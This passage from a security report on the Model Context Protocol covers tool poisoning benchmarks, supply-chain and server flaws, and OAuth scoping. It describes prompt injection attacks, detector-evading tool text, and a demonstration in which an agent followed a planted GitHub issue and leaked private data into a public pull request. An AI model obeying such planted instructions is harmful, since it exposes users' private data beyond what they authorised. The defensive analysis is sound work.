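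A warning in the documentation doesn't help a user who doesn't know the file exists. Users can reduce the risk by starting agents only in folders whose contents they know, and by making an empty folder for quick jobs. A subfolder of Downloads isn't safe either, because Claude Code also looks for instruction files in the folders above it. If an agent has already followed a planted file, deleting the file leaves the changed settings in place. The user has to remove unknown tool servers and service addresses by hand and replace the agent's tokens.

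### How often poisoned definitions work

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source tool servers in 2025 and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark from 45 live servers with 353 real tools, then wrote 1,312 malicious test cases and ran them on 20 models. The attack success rate reached 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases, so most failed attacks failed for reasons other than an explicit refusal.

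*MCP-ITP*, by Li and colleagues (January 2026), examined implicit tool poisoning, in which the poisoned tool never runs but its text leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool with more authority. Their program wrote tool definitions and revised them using feedback from two models, one that evaluated whether the attack worked and one that tried to detect it. On MCPTox cases with 12 models, the highest attack success rate was 84.2% and the lowest detection rate was 0.3%. These results show that a scanner's performance on clumsy, handwritten attacks is a poor guide to how well it will detect text that an attacker has revised to get past it.

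In November 2025, Huang and colleagues compared seven host applications by connecting them to a malicious server and trying four attacks on each. The poisoned tools contained instructions to read private files, record the use of all other tools, create a link with a disguised address, and download and run a script.

| Application | Model | Read private files | Record tool use | Disguised link | Run a script |
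|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cursor | Several (default setting) | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
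| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

The applications blocked 16 of the 28 attacks and partly limited seven, while five succeeded completely, four of them in Cursor. Some of these results are poor evidence of whether an application can recognise an attack. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers could not create such a link. Cursor and Cline ran the script when the researchers explicitly asked them to, which is a weaker test of poisoning than a request that never mentions a script.

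Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the private files in Claude Desktop and Continue, while Claude Code offered only partial protection with the same model. But much of the blocking came from the model's own refusals, and Cursor, the outlier, used a mix of models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the application from that of the model. It also gives one verdict per combination instead of a rate over many attempts.

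Before any tool ran, five of the seven applications accepted tool definitions without checking them for malicious text, and the other two checked only partially. Only Cline scored high on letting users see a tool's parameters, but its approval window, like Claude Desktop's, could still require users to scroll sideways to see a long value.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may resist crude instructions better. But agents still followed planted text that resembled routine work in two recent tests of related attacks, Forever's experiments and Singh, Yang and Chen's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026). *IssueTrojanBench* tested coding agents in July with 696 malicious variants of six bug reports for two open-source projects, and measured an attack success rate of 79%. Bug reports are content that an agent reads during its work, not tool definitions, so this figure can't stand in for a current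 rate of tool poisoning.

### The checks, in order

**Known publisher.** The reviewer starts from the website of the company whose service the tool connects to and follows its link to the package. Searching a registry is less reliable because anyone could have chosen the package's name. This check would have exposed postmark-mcp as unofficial. The check is weaker when an attacker gets into the distribution channel. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The copy bore Anthropic's name, so users who checked only the name would have accepted it. According to an Anthropic employee, the versions on the company's own channels were unaffected.

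The reviewer reads the complete tool definitions as the server sends them, including parameter descriptions, and does the same for skills and instruction files. A summary in a settings window is not enough, and PolicyLayer, a security vendor, warns that many clients cut descriptions short. Text about other tools, private files, secrecy or priority over other servers is suspicious. For example, there is no reason for a calculator's description to mention email. Reading catches most hidden instructions and shadowing, though a carefully worded order can pass for routine guidance, as the one in the Downloads folder did. It also doesn't show what the code does. Where the code is available, someone should read it too, or at least run the tool in a sandbox and watch where it connects.

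**Pinning a version or hash** means that the host keeps using one reviewed version until someone decides to change it. Some registries allow a publisher to put different code under the same version number. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, so any change to the content produces a different hash. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious update.

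Pinning preserves any attack the reviewer missed, and it delays security fixes. A package hash also does not detect changes in tool definitions that are built into the program. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the same program returned one description on its first start and a different one later, so its package hash would have stayed the same. The host therefore needs a second hash, computed from the definitions the server returns. For a remote server, this is the only hash available, because the code runs on someone else's machine and its operator can change it without the user knowing.

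When the hash of the definitions changes, the host should suspend the affected tools until the user approves the new text, shown with the old text and the differences marked. PolicyLayer recommends that hosts never accept a replacement silently. Requiring renewed approval would have interrupted the WhatsApp attack at its second step. The rule has to cover skills from a server too, since they can also change. Renewed approval fails if definitions change so often that users stop reading, and it can't detect new behaviour behind an unchanged description. An organisation can reduce the burden by having one person review each change for everyone.

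**Signing.** A publisher signs a package or definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone without the private key alters the content. This protects against tampering in a marketplace or on the way to the user, but only if the host already knows which key to expect. A signature proves who published a tool but doesn't prove that the tool is harmless. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp could have validly signed all 16 versions.

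MCP doesn't require servers to sign their tool definitions. Huang and colleagues recommend that hosts verify a signature before registering a tool. They also cite a proposal by Bhatt and colleagues that ties tool definitions to OAuth to prevent impersonation and rug pulls. Until hosts support such checks, signing is mostly available for the packages that contain local servers.

**Registry screening.** A registry can verify publishers, scan their uploads and remove any found to be malicious. The official MCP registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the directories that reuse its listings. A listing in the official registry makes impersonation harder but doesn't mean anyone has examined the tool.

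Scanning catches known malware and careless attacks, such as large numbers of similar skills from one campaign. It does worse with text that an attacker has tested against detectors, and a scan of a remote server covers only what the server returned that day. Removing a package from a registry comes later still, and doesn't delete the copies people have already installed. By October 26, for example, npm listed only a placeholder for the package named in the Downloads file, but installed copies were unaffected. An organisation can find those copies through the version numbers in its inventory.

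## Finding ordinary software flaws in tool servers

A tool server with a known publisher, harmless definitions and a pinned version can still let an attacker in through a programming mistake. Most of these mistakes have long been known in web security. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from the security-testing software company PortSwigger, treats an MCP server as a web API, a service that other programs call over the web. Any program that can reach the server can send it requests, even without an AI assistant, and the server can have the same flaws as other APIs.

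### Why old flaws return

Web developers have learned to distrust anything a visitor types into a form. The developer of a tool server may assume that someone has already checked its input, because the input comes from a model through a host application that the user chose. But the host may check only the format of a call, and a parameter declared as text could contain a city name, the path to a private file or the address of a machine on a company's internal network.

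In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. In all six agent frameworks they evaluated, the host software then ran the repeated text as a real call. A tool server therefore can't tell from a valid call whether the user wanted the action, or even whether the model was calling the tool or just repeating text.

Ananto and colleagues also sent tools inputs that had the right format but broke a limit implied by the tool's own description, such as a file path outside the permitted folder. They verified bugs in 118 of 273 open-source servers, or 43%. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found only 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 code repositories. By May 2026, 67 of these had CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws. The results differ partly because Sun and colleagues looked for three types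 of flaw and counted only those they could get an agent to trigger, while Ananto and colleagues tested for many more types and didn't require a successful attack through an agent. For a server that only an agent can reach, the *VIPER-MCP* count is closer to the actual risk.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported flaws in 45 servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Of the flaws, 27 were command injection, nine were path traversal (opening files outside the permitted folder) and three were request forgery. Attackers could trigger 40 of the 53 through a tool call.

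Organisations may also review tool servers less carefully than other software with the same access. *Breaking the Control Plane*, the outline of a TROOPERS conference talk, describes servers that run with production credentials but that companies treat as developer tools and rarely assess as infrastructure.

### Three flaws and their standard fixes

**Command injection** occurs when a tool pastes a parameter into a shell command without making it safe. As with SQL injection, punctuation in the parameter can end the intended command and start another. An attacker who can influence the parameter, for example through a document the agent reads, can then run programs with the server's permissions.

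The standard fix is to start the program directly and pass each argument as a separate value, so no shell interprets it. Some programs have options that run other commands, so the tool should also accept only the options and values it needs.

An early flaw in MCP's own developer tools had a similar effect. MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, can start other programs on the developer's computer. In May 2025 the security blog mbgsec (2025) explained that Inspector accepted connections from other machines, and that a web page could make a developer's browser send Inspector a request that ran a command. Versions before 0.14.1 didn't authenticate such requests, a flaw now listed as CVE-2025-49596. Because Inspector is meant to run commands, the fix was to require authentication and check where requests came from.

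**Server-side request forgery** lets an attacker make a server contact an address the attacker chooses. Tools that fetch web pages are especially prone to it. The attacker plants text that leads the agent to request that address, and the server fetches it from inside its own network. The request may then reach internal services behind a firewall, or the metadata service that gives a cloud machine its credentials.

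The standard fix is to check the numerical (IP) address behind a web address and refuse private ones. Checking the name alone isn't enough, because a domain's owner decides which IP address it leads to. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the name leads to a public address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects, so the server must check the address it actually connects to. It must also check every redirect, since a permitted site can redirect to a forbidden address. A tool that needs to reach only a few hosts can use a list of permitted ones, but it still has to control redirects.

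In **stored script injection**, an attacker saves a script in content that an application later displays to someone else, whose browser runs the script as part of the application. The standard fix is to encode the content so that the browser displays it as text. If users need formatting, the application can use a well-tested filter that removes scripts.

This flaw became relevant to tool servers with MCP Apps, part of the July 2026 revision of the protocol. MCP Apps let a server send an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, which the host displays inside the conversation. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes how an attacker can use a tool to store a script that runs when another user or an agent opens the app.

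Hosts display these pages in a sandboxed frame, which keeps a script from directly reading or controlling the rest of the host application. The script can still read and change the frame's contents, so it could copy what the user types there or show a false account number. An app can also request tool calls through the host, so the protection depends on which calls the host allows and whether it prompts the user first. Gal Meiri, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, writes that the revision leaves developers to build these security boundaries.

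### Five fixes for request forgery

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five unrelated organisations had fixed request forgery flaws in their MCP servers after he reported them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the cases, though the evidence differs from case to case.

| Organisation | Flaw | Evidence |
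|---|---|---|
| Google | Database toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led | Public advisory and CVE record |
| JPMorgan Chase | One of two page-fetching tools accepted any address | Mohiuddin's account |
| Weaviate, a database company | Settings allowed addresses other than Google's | Mohiuddin's account |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Open-data server fetched addresses that others supplied | Mohiuddin's account |
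| City of Tangerang, Indonesia | Same type of flaw | Mohiuddin's account |

The flaw in Google's toolbox, CVE-2026-14540, had been public since July 31. The official record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin and covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox partly sanitized its input, but an attacker could supply a path that made the intended website redirect the request elsewhere. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

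Google itself assigned the severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), initially had no independent assessment, and sec-certs' *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists the severity as medium. The official record reports no known exploitation.

Mohiuddin says JPMorgan's security team confirmed his finding, which he describes as medium severity, and deployed a fix. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

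### The dispute over local servers

A host usually starts a local tool server by running a command from its settings, then communicates with it over MCP's stdio transport. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a design flaw because Anthropic's official development kits run whatever command they receive, even if the program it starts is not a tool server.

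This is dangerous when an outsider can supply the command. People who edit the settings on their own computers could already run the command themselves. But some web applications let visitors configure tool servers, which could let them run commands on the application's machine. OX ran commands on six live platforms. It also found that an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands through the code editor Windsurf without any action by the user.

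OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary by the developer of a competing security product, OX confirmed 7,374 public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A server that uses the stdio transport isn't necessarily vulnerable, because an attacker still needs a way to supply the command. OX also cites 150 million downloads of affected packages, which Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls plausible but unverified.

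Anthropic declined to change the protocol. The commentary quotes its reply to OX: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected", and that the rest of its position comes from OX. Anthropic did change its security guidance to recommend caution with stdio. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, which developers use to build agents and tool servers, also denied that the protocol was at fault. The security company ARMO argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package.

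OX proposed that the development kits run only commands declared in a manifest, block risky programs by default and require developers to opt in before using variable commands. It also wanted marketplaces to require signed security manifests. OX cited Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, as evidence that application developers can't solve the problem alone. Flowise permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got around the filter by using an option of a permitted program. This result also suggests a weakness in OX's proposal to block risky programs, since a permitted program can be risky too.

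ARMO's comparison is fair for people who install a server on their own computer, but not for a web application that passes a visitor's input to the launcher. In that case, the application's developer made the mistake, though safer defaults in the development kits would have made it harder to make.

### Whether the protocol causes the flaws

Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that request forgery in MCP servers had a structural cause. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce the same flaw, and he sees the five fixes as confirmation. GitLab's vulnerability database also lists the flaw in an unrelated open-data server, and Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes it in Microsoft's MarkItDown server.

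But the prediction would also come true if request forgery were a common mistake in software that fetches web addresses. The security company CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that found the flaw in 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers. If the true rate is close to that, a researcher who checks enough places will find the flaw at a bank and a government, whatever the cause.

The same mistake also occurs outside MCP. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports that a toolkit for adding AI to websites fetched user-supplied addresses without checking them, in parts that used interfaces other than MCP. JPMorgan's case is also evidence against blaming the protocol, because only one of the MCP tools involved had the flaw. JPMorgan's other fetching tool had a check, and the Amazon project from which JPMorgan copied the server never fetched the caller's address.

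Mohiuddin's draft guidance, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), criticizes the MCP specification for containing no binding security requirements. The specification did contain warnings, however. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an earlier flaw in Google's toolbox that left local servers open to DNS rebinding from a malicious web page, though MCP already advised servers to check which website a request came from. Google added a missing control in version 0.25.0, but to avoid breaking existing installations, it kept allowing every host by default and added a warning at start-up. Written advice didn't produce a safe default even at Google, so a ready-made safe fetching function in the development kits would probably help more than another warning.

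One risk during login comes more directly from the protocol. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of MCP threats, explains that a client learns how to log in by fetching several addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server can supply internal addresses, and an unprotected client will fetch them. Any client that follows this process needs protection, whatever its tools do.

The evidence on the five fixes supports a weaker claim than Mohiuddin's. Agent tools make request forgery easy to introduce because a model often supplies the address to fetch, but developers using MCP can still check that address first.

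### The order of work for a reviewer

1. **Validate resolved addresses.** The reviewer lists every parameter that can become all or part of a web address, then confirms that the server checks the IP address when it connects. A harmless page on an internal test machine can show whether the check works. The test is necessary because the check itself may be faulty. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.2, in the two functions that a page-fetching server used to validate addresses.

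2. **Restrict redirects.** The server should not follow them by default. If a tool needs redirects, every new destination must pass the same check as the first. The reviewer can test this with a page that redirects to the internal test machine.

3. **Isolate the process.** The server should run in a container or under a separate account, with access only to the files and network destinations it needs. The operating system or container should enforce these limits, so that they still apply when the server's own checks fail. Isolation also limits the damage from command injection, but it can't protect data that the server needs for its work.

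4. **Require authentication on every request.** The reviewer calls each tool with no credential, an expired one and one that belongs to a user without permission. Hiding a tool from the list doesn't stop someone from calling it. For a server that anyone on the internet can reach, this step should come first. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) reports that the first MCP flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities was a login check in LiteLLM, a gateway for AI models. When the check failed, it let requests through.

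5. **Patch, and read the advisory.** KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five flaws in the official TypeScript development kit, disclosed on October 20. For three of them, developers had to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. Scanners that search by CVE number can also miss flaws that don't have one yet, as with the Laravel toolkit. Shi and colleagues found that fixes took an average of 37.3 days, and that four of 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. The reviewer should therefore repeat the relevant test after updating.

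If no fix exists, the safest choice is to disable the tool. Shi and colleagues tested a stopgap that adds security warnings to tool definitions and makes the model reconsider each call. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 56.61% to 0.04%. But the flaw stays in the server, and an attacker who can call the server directly can bypass the model.

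## Limiting the authority given to an agent

A tool server with no known flaws still acts with whatever authority its user has granted, so that authority should be no greater than the task requires. Users normally grant authority to remote tool servers through OAuth.

### One grant, step by step

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store, a remote tool server that the assistant has never contacted. The user owns the access, and the assistant's MCP client requests it. An authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues a token, which the tool server checks.

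1. The client sends the tool server a request without a token. The server refuses and points the client to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The refusal can also name the scope the request needs, such as permission to read files.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's details and opens the user's browser there. Its request names the client, the scope it wants and the tool server where it will use the token. The request also includes a hash of a random secret that the client keeps to itself.
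3. The user logs in at the authorization server and sees a consent page.
4. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the client through the browser. The client exchanges the code and its secret for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, the tool server checks that the token is valid, unexpired, meant for this server and broad enough for the action.

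The token in this example lets the agent read files. If the agent later tries to delete one, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve a broader token, a process called step-up authorization.

Tokens can still end up broader than the task requires. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), if the server's first refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises servers to list only a minimal set. Step-up authorization only adds scopes, because the client requests the new ones along with all the earlier ones. After months of use, a connection may have far more permissions than the current task needs. The simplest remedy is a new grant with the smallest scope.

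The user consents when granting the agent access, but the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth can be used to check whether a grant is valid, but not whether the user still wants a particular action.

### Where a token works, and for how long

Audience binding makes a token valid at only one tool server. Suppose a company's file store and payroll server trust the same authorization server. Without audience binding, a dishonest operator of the file store could collect the tokens sent there and use them at the payroll server. With audience binding, each token names its intended server, and the payroll server must reject any token meant for the file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires tool servers to make this check, but the binding works only if the authorization server supports it.

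Token passthrough undermines that protection. A tool server often has to call another service, such as the storage provider that holds the files. With passthrough, it forwards the client's token instead of using its own. The second service's log may then record the wrong identity, and a thief with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay. MCP forbids passthrough and requires the tool server to obtain a separate token for the second service.

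Some product features seem to conflict with this rule. For example, GitHub (2026) announced a mode in which a company runs one shared copy of GitHub's tool server "with OAuth token forwarding". A reviewer who encounters such a feature should check which service the forwarded token was issued for.

A thief can use a stolen token only until it expires. A token might last only ten minutes, but a personal access token, which a developer creates by hand and pastes into a program's settings, may work for months. In September 2025 GitHub (2025) added OAuth with short-lived credentials to its hosted tool server as a safer alternative to personal access tokens.

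An authorization server can issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that users don't have to log in again every ten minutes. This makes a refresh token more valuable to a thief than an access token. MCP requires the authorization server to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't reliably keep a permanent secret, such as desktop programs. The July revision recommends but doesn't require short-lived access tokens, even after the NSA's criticism.

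Revoking a grant stops the client from obtaining new tokens, but an existing access token may keep working until it expires, because some tool servers check only its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. People may also hesitate to revoke a broad token because every workflow that depends on it will stop. Issuing a separate, narrow token for each agent and tool server makes revocation less disruptive.

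### How a proxy server becomes a confused deputy

Many tool servers are proxies that connect agents to another company's service, such as a cloud drive. The drive may identify the proxy by one fixed ID, even though many MCP clients connect through it. If the drive records a user's consent in a cookie, and the proxy lets anyone register a client without asking users to approve it, an attacker can gain access that the user never agreed to.

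1. The user connects a legitimate assistant through the proxy and approves access on the drive's consent page. The drive sets a cookie that records consent for the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers another client with the proxy, gives a return address under the attacker's control, and sends the user a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The user clicks the link. The drive recognises the cookie and the proxy's ID, so it skips the consent page.
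4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can reach the user's files through the proxy.

The drive can't prevent this by itself, because both clients appear under the same ID. The proxy can tell them apart, and MCP requires it to record which clients each user has approved and to show its own consent page before it contacts the drive. That page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. The attack doesn't involve a language model, so making models more resistant to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

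### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an agent can leak private data even when OAuth works correctly. In the demonstration, a user had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official tool server, with access to both public and private repositories. The attacker put instructions for the agent in an issue filed on the public repository.

The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running Claude 4 Opus, read the planted issue and fetched data from the private repositories. It put the data in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked text included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant had set up the repositories for the demonstration. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant noted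 that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

The token was valid and allowed the agent to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant therefore argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server's code. Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own security product could enforce. The rule would have let the agent read the public issues but blocked its first call to a private repository.

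GitHub later added several protections to the server. In August 2025, it introduced a scanner that looks for passwords and other credentials in tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scanner would miss other private details, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad. In December, GitHub added a filter for invisible text, which is on by default, and an optional lockdown mode for public repositories (GitHub, 2025). Lockdown mode hides issues and comments by people who don't have permission to change the code. It would keep a stranger's planted issue from the agent, but it would also hide bug reports from the public, so a maintainer can't use it when they want the agent's help with those reports.

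A narrower token would also have prevented the leak. Suppose a user has 40 repositories, of which 30 are private and 10 are public. A token that permits reading and writing on all of them grants 80 permissions:

40 × 2 = 80

Summarising the issues in one public repository requires one permission, read access to that repository. The broad token's other 79 permissions don't help with the task, but an attacker who steers the agent can use them. A leak like the one in the demonstration requires read access to a private repository and write access to a public one. The broad token allows 30 × 10 = 300 such pairs, and the narrow token allows none.

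Removing only the write permissions would leave 40. The agent could no longer publish anything on GitHub, but it could still read private code, and a tool from another server might send that code out. It is therefore worth limiting both what the agent can do and which repositories it can access. GitHub's fine-grained tokens let users do this, and GitHub refuses any call that exceeds the token's permissions, even if the tool server offers the model a tool for it.

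Narrow scopes don't stop prompt injection, because the service checks the token only after the model has chosen an action. With the narrow token, the model could follow the instructions in the planted issue and try to open a private repository. That attempt would fail, but the model could still give the user a false summary, which requires no extra permission. Some jobs also need broad access. An agent that answers email has to read and send messages, and no scope can distinguish a reply the user wants from one an attacker has requested.

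### How MCP's authorization rules developed

MCP had no authorization framework at its launch, and its maintainers have revised the rules in each release since.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework |
| March 2025 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers issue tokens; clients must name the tool server a token is for |
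| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with metadata documents; servers can request extra scopes when needed |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when a response names one; client credentials work with one issuer only; no protocol sessions |

Model Context Protocol introduced its authorization framework in March 2025. Parecki (2025), who works on OAuth standards at the identity company Okta, explained that after the June revision, tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in, so the developer of a small tool could leave these jobs to an existing login system. The June revision also required clients to name the server each token was intended for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens for other services (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November revision added step-by-step consent, which made it practical to start with a token that grants few permissions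 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Authorization is still optional in MCP, and MCP's authorization rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server that communicates through stdio takes its credentials from the computer's environment, often as a long-lived key in a settings file, so a reviewer has to check that key separately.

### The July 2026 revision

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed protocol sessions. Previously, a client could open a session with a server and receive a session ID, which it sent with every request. Anyone who stole the ID might have been able to pose as that client. Now each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer.

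This removes the session ID as a target, but Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that clients can attach unsigned details about themselves to each request. If a server uses those details to decide who has access, an attacker could claim to be an administrator. The server should rely on the verified token instead.

Issuer validation protects against mix-up attacks. An agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them could try to make the client send the attacker a code from an honest one. The client's random secret doesn't prevent this, because the client would send the secret along with the code.

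Clients must now record which authorization server they expect a response from. If the response includes the issuer's name, the client must check that it matches the recorded server before using the authorization code. Some authorization servers neither include the name nor indicate that they support including it, and the client then proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

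A client may also have its own credentials, separate from the user's token, to identify itself to an authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to store these with the name of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with any other. If a tool server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register again. This prevents a malicious tool server from naming a new authorization server to collect the client's old credentials.

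The maintainers now recommend client metadata documents for clients and servers with no earlier relationship. The client's ID is a web address, and the document at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The older method, dynamic registration, typically created a new ID for each copy of an application. According to Model Context Protocol, an administrator might see hundreds or thousands of entries for the same program, and anyone could add more.

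A metadata document shows who controls a web domain, but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the authorization code. A malicious local program can present a well-known assistant's document as its own, and the consent page will show the assistant's name. Authorization servers should display an extra warning when the code will go to a program on the user's computer. They also need protection against request forgery, since they fetch an address that a stranger supplied. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) defines the method in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth.

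Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional extension that lets an administrator decide which tool servers employees may use. The administrator does this through the organisation's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. Employees get these connections when they log in, without approving each one (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). Central control makes it easier to remove a suspect server for everyone, but an administrator's mistake also affects everyone. Employees also no longer see a consent page, where they might notice an excessive request.

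The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the authorization changes apply long-established OAuth practices rather than new concepts. How much the changes help depends on adoption, because older clients and servers still work and may not perform the new checks. A reviewer should therefore record which revision each connection uses.

### Checking state handles against the caller

Some tools still have to keep information between calls. A shop's tool server, for example, must track the items in a basket. As Model Context Protocol (2026) describes, the server can create a state handle, such as a basket number, and return it in the tool's result. The model includes the handle as an ordinary argument when it adds an item or confirms the order.

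The maintainers consider it an advantage that the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. But this puts the handle in the same context as text from outsiders. Kale warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant a handle, and calls such a handle a valid credential. The handle is a valid credential only if the server accepts it from anyone who presents it, which MCP forbids. The server should store the basket under both the handle and the user's ID, and take the ID from the verified token.

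Suppose Bob obtains the handle for Alice's basket. When he sends it to the server, his request carries his own token, so the server looks for the handle among Bob's baskets, finds nothing and refuses. If Bob instead plants the handle of his own basket in text that Alice's agent reads, the agent's request also fails, because the server looks for that handle among Alice's baskets.

The server has to make this check on every request because no session links one call to the next, and each call may reach a different copy of the server with no record that an earlier one passed. Long random handles are hard to guess, and expiry limits how long a stolen one works, but neither replaces the identity check, since a handle can leak through a conversation or a log. The check can't stop a planted instruction from making Alice's agent confirm Alice's own order, because the token and the handle both belong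 to her.

A server that pauses to ask the user a question may give the client a block of saved state, which the client returns with the answer. The server must verify that nobody has changed the state. Zavodchik and colleagues note that MCP leaves the verification method to developers.

A flaw in GitHub's tool server shows the risk of not tying stored state to the right user. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes shared installations with lockdown mode on. The server kept one store of access information for everyone and set it up with the first user's credentials, so it ran other users' lockdown checks with those credentials instead of their own.

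### Borrowed identity and delegated identity

Many agents present a token that identifies only their user, or work in the user's logged-in browser, so the service records their actions as the user's. An investigator may then be unable to tell the agent's changes from the user's. Blocking the agent may also mean blocking the user.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and let it act on the user's behalf. The IETF described both arrangements in its 2020 standard for exchanging tokens, RFC 8693. With impersonation, the token identifies only the user, while with delegation it also names the party acting for them in an "actor" field.

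A service can use the actor field to set separate rules for the agent. For example, if the user can open 40 repositories but the company permits the agent to work on only three, the service can limit the agent to those three. It can also record both the user's and the agent's names, and revoke the agent's access without revoking the user's.

RFC 8693 defines the format of such tokens but not how to ask a user to approve a particular agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka proposed a way to do this in a 2025 IETF draft. The client names the agent in its request, the user approves that agent on the consent page, and the resulting token identifies both the user and the agent. The draft began as an individual proposal, and the IETF publishes such proposals without endorsing them.

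The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, also favours delegation. Its October 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommended that agents prove what authority a user has given them while remaining distinguishable from that user. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments on prompt injection and on how to identify agents, limit their authority and trace their actions. Neither paper is binding, so a buyer should ask whether a product supports delegation and look at a sample log entry.

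Dissanayaka explains that MCP's client metadata documents identify a client without authenticating a specific agent. Two agents running in the same application may therefore look identical to a tool server.

An agent with its own identity can also have too much authority. Suppose a company assistant can open every folder, and an employee who can open only five asks it for a file from a sixth. If the service checks only the assistant's permissions, the employee gets a file they aren't allowed to open. This is called a confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the service should allow only what both the employee and the assistant are permitted to do. Even then, the employee's name may disappear from the record if the assistant passes the work to another agent.

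### Signed payment mandates

In the Agent Payments Protocol, the evidence of what a user authorised takes the form of digitally signed records called mandates. The version that Google released in September 2025 had three types:

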